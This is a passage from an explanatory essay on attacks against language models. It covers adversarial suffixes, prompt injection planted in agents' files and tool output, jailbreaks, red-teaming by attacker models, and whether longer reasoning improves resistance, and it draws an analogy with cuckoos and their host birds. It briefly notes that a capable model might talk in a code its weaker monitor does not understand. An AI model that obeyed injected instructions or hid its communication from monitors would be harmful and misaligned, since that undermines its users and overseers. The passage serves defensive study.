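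*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* tested models from two families, ranging from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. The researchers trained most of them to classify text, then used a search algorithm to find short strings that caused errors when added to the end of an input. Among models not trained to resist attacks, larger ones were harder to fool on some tasks but not on others. On judging whether film reviews were positive, attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time against the smallest model in one family and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam detection, one model was easier to fool than another less than a fiftieth its size.

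Training against attacks helped models of every size, often reducing the attacks' success rate from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computation. They were also more resistant when the attacking string moved from the end of the input to a point 90% of the way through. When the string moved to the beginning, the training no longer reliably protected models of any size, so the models had not learned to ignore irrelevant strings wherever they appeared.

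The researchers also compared how much computation each side needed to keep attacks succeeding 2% of the time. At every model size, when the defender doubled its computation, the attacker could keep up by less than doubling its own. For example, if the attacker's computation had to grow with the square root of the defender's, a defender that used 100 times as much would force the attacker to use only 10 times as much. But larger models started from a better position, and if that trend continued, attacking a large enough model, larger than any in the study, would take more computation than defending it.

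In more recent tests on agents, a model's capability was only weakly related to how well it resisted attack. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) planted commands in file names, settings files and program output while 19 models worked through 40 computing tasks. Average attack success ranged from 3.2% to 41.9% across models. Its correlation with scores on a general knowledge and reasoning test was −0.28, so those scores accounted for only about 8% of the variation. In a harder set of cases, adding security instructions to the prompt lowered attack success from 58.2% to 14.3%, though it made some models less useful. Dziemian and colleagues also found only a weak link between capability and resistance. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a highly capable model.

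These comparisons can't fully separate the effect of capability from that of developers' safety efforts. The companies with the most capable models may also spend the most on defending them. If so, even the weak correlation would overstate the effect of capability.

The attacking model's capability matters too. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. More capable models were better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacking model. This gives developers an advantage over people who have only weaker models, but not over those who can use the target itself, or an equally good model, to write the attacks.

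A successful attack can also do more harm when the model is more capable. Jailbreaks often make a model less able to do the task the attacker wants. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that this loss averaged 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for the more capable Claude Opus 4.6. The AI Security Institute says a capable model may also be easier to attack if it can converse in a language or code that the weaker model monitoring it doesn't understand.

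### Whether more reasoning helps

Developers can let a model reason for longer before it answers, without retraining it. Zaremba and colleagues tested whether this helps a model resist attacks. In one test, o1-preview and o1-mini had to solve arithmetic problems and ignore a marked passage in which an attacker tried to make them answer "42". For any fixed amount of attacker effort, the attacker's success rate usually fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. The same happened in most tests with commands planted in web pages.

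Longer reasoning did not help models resist an attacking program that could rephrase requests for harmful information. At every level of reasoning, the program succeeded within a few attempts, often by removing the harmful purpose from the request. The reply might then be useful to a criminal without clearly breaking any rule. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguous rules. Longer reasoning can help a model apply a clear rule, but it can't determine what counts as a violation if the designers haven't specified it.

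Forty human testers also tried to get o1-preview to break its rules. They succeeded at every level of reasoning, but longer reasoning raised the average number of attempts per success from 11.0 at the lowest level to 22.6 at the highest. The three levels in between differed little.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar pattern in 12 smaller open models. As the limit on reasoning rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of planted instructions that one model ignored, as its prompt had told it to, rose from about 35% to 75%. Resistance to harmful requests hardly changed.

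The benefit can reverse if attackers can read the reasoning, because a secret that appears there has leaked even if the final answer omits it. If each token had a 0.01% chance of revealing the secret, the chance of a leak would be about 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. When Wu and colleagues counted secrets revealed in the reasoning, one model's resistance to such attacks fell by roughly 60% as its reasoning grew longer. Exposed reasoning matters less for an injection meant to trigger an action, since a model can mention a command in its reasoning without obeying it.

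*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps more when the attacked input resembles the model's training data. On this view, models that training has already made robust benefit most from extra reasoning. It would supplement good training without replacing it, and an attacker could avoid its effects by finding an unfamiliar kind of input.

According to Zaremba and colleagues, a model can respond safely only if it can separate the parts of its input, its designers have specified what is allowed, and it knows those rules and can apply them to unfamiliar cases. They say longer reasoning helps only with applying the rules. A model that mistakes a stranger's text for its user's could therefore reason carefully and still follow the stranger's instructions.

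### Which lessons carry over

Some lessons from hosts follow from probability or logic and apply to anything that has to detect fakes. Others depend on how birds breed and inherit traits.

| Lesson from hosts | What it depends on | Does it hold for language models? |
|---|---|---|
| Rarer fakes call for stronger evidence before rejection | Probability and the harm from each error | Yes, but a developer that avoids some of the harm may set a different threshold |
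| A mark protects only a receiver that checks it | Logic | Yes |
| Defences that rely on the same cue tend to fail together | Probability | Yes |
| Limiting damage helps even when recognition fails | Average losses | Yes, unless one success does all the damage |
| A good early defence can prevent a later one from evolving | Selection, and the chance to breed again | Only as a warning, since developers can add a defence before they need it |
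| Unused defences may fade over decades or centuries | Inheritance, learning and the defence's drawbacks | The drawbacks matter, but the timing does not carry over |
| The side with more to lose adapts faster | Differences in survival and reproduction | Only if the side that can improve the defence also suffers the losses |

The expectation that attackers will keep finding new weaknesses also depends little on biology, since Krakauer and Johnstone's simulated signallers kept finding them without being modelled on any particular species.

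The comparison with hosts and parasites is useful only if its predictions could be wrong. One prediction is that a defence developed against a fixed collection of attacks will do much worse against new attackers who get feedback, even when it protects a very capable model. This prediction would be wrong if, over several generations of models, independent teams with thousands of attempts each succeeded about as rarely as the fixed attacks did.

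A second prediction is that greater capability alone will not make a model learn the intended goal rather than a proxy. If a weak and a strong model received the same safety training, and each faced attackers as capable as itself, the two should be about equally vulnerable. If the strong model resisted much better, that would support the view that capable models come to learn the intended goal.

Reed warblers soon reduced their defences when cuckoos became rare, but blackbirds kept a defence that did them little harm. If companies behave similarly, those that see few attacks will drop defences that inconvenience users, such as frequent requests for approval, sooner than defences that users hardly notice. If companies kept both kinds equally long, the birds would be a poor guide to their behaviour.

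Finally, if the lesson from host birds holds, developers who had to compensate users for losses from prompt injection would accept more false refusals or restrict what their agents can do. If they changed nothing even when the compensation was large enough to affect their profits, then bearing the losses would influence companies' defenses less than it influences birds' defenses.
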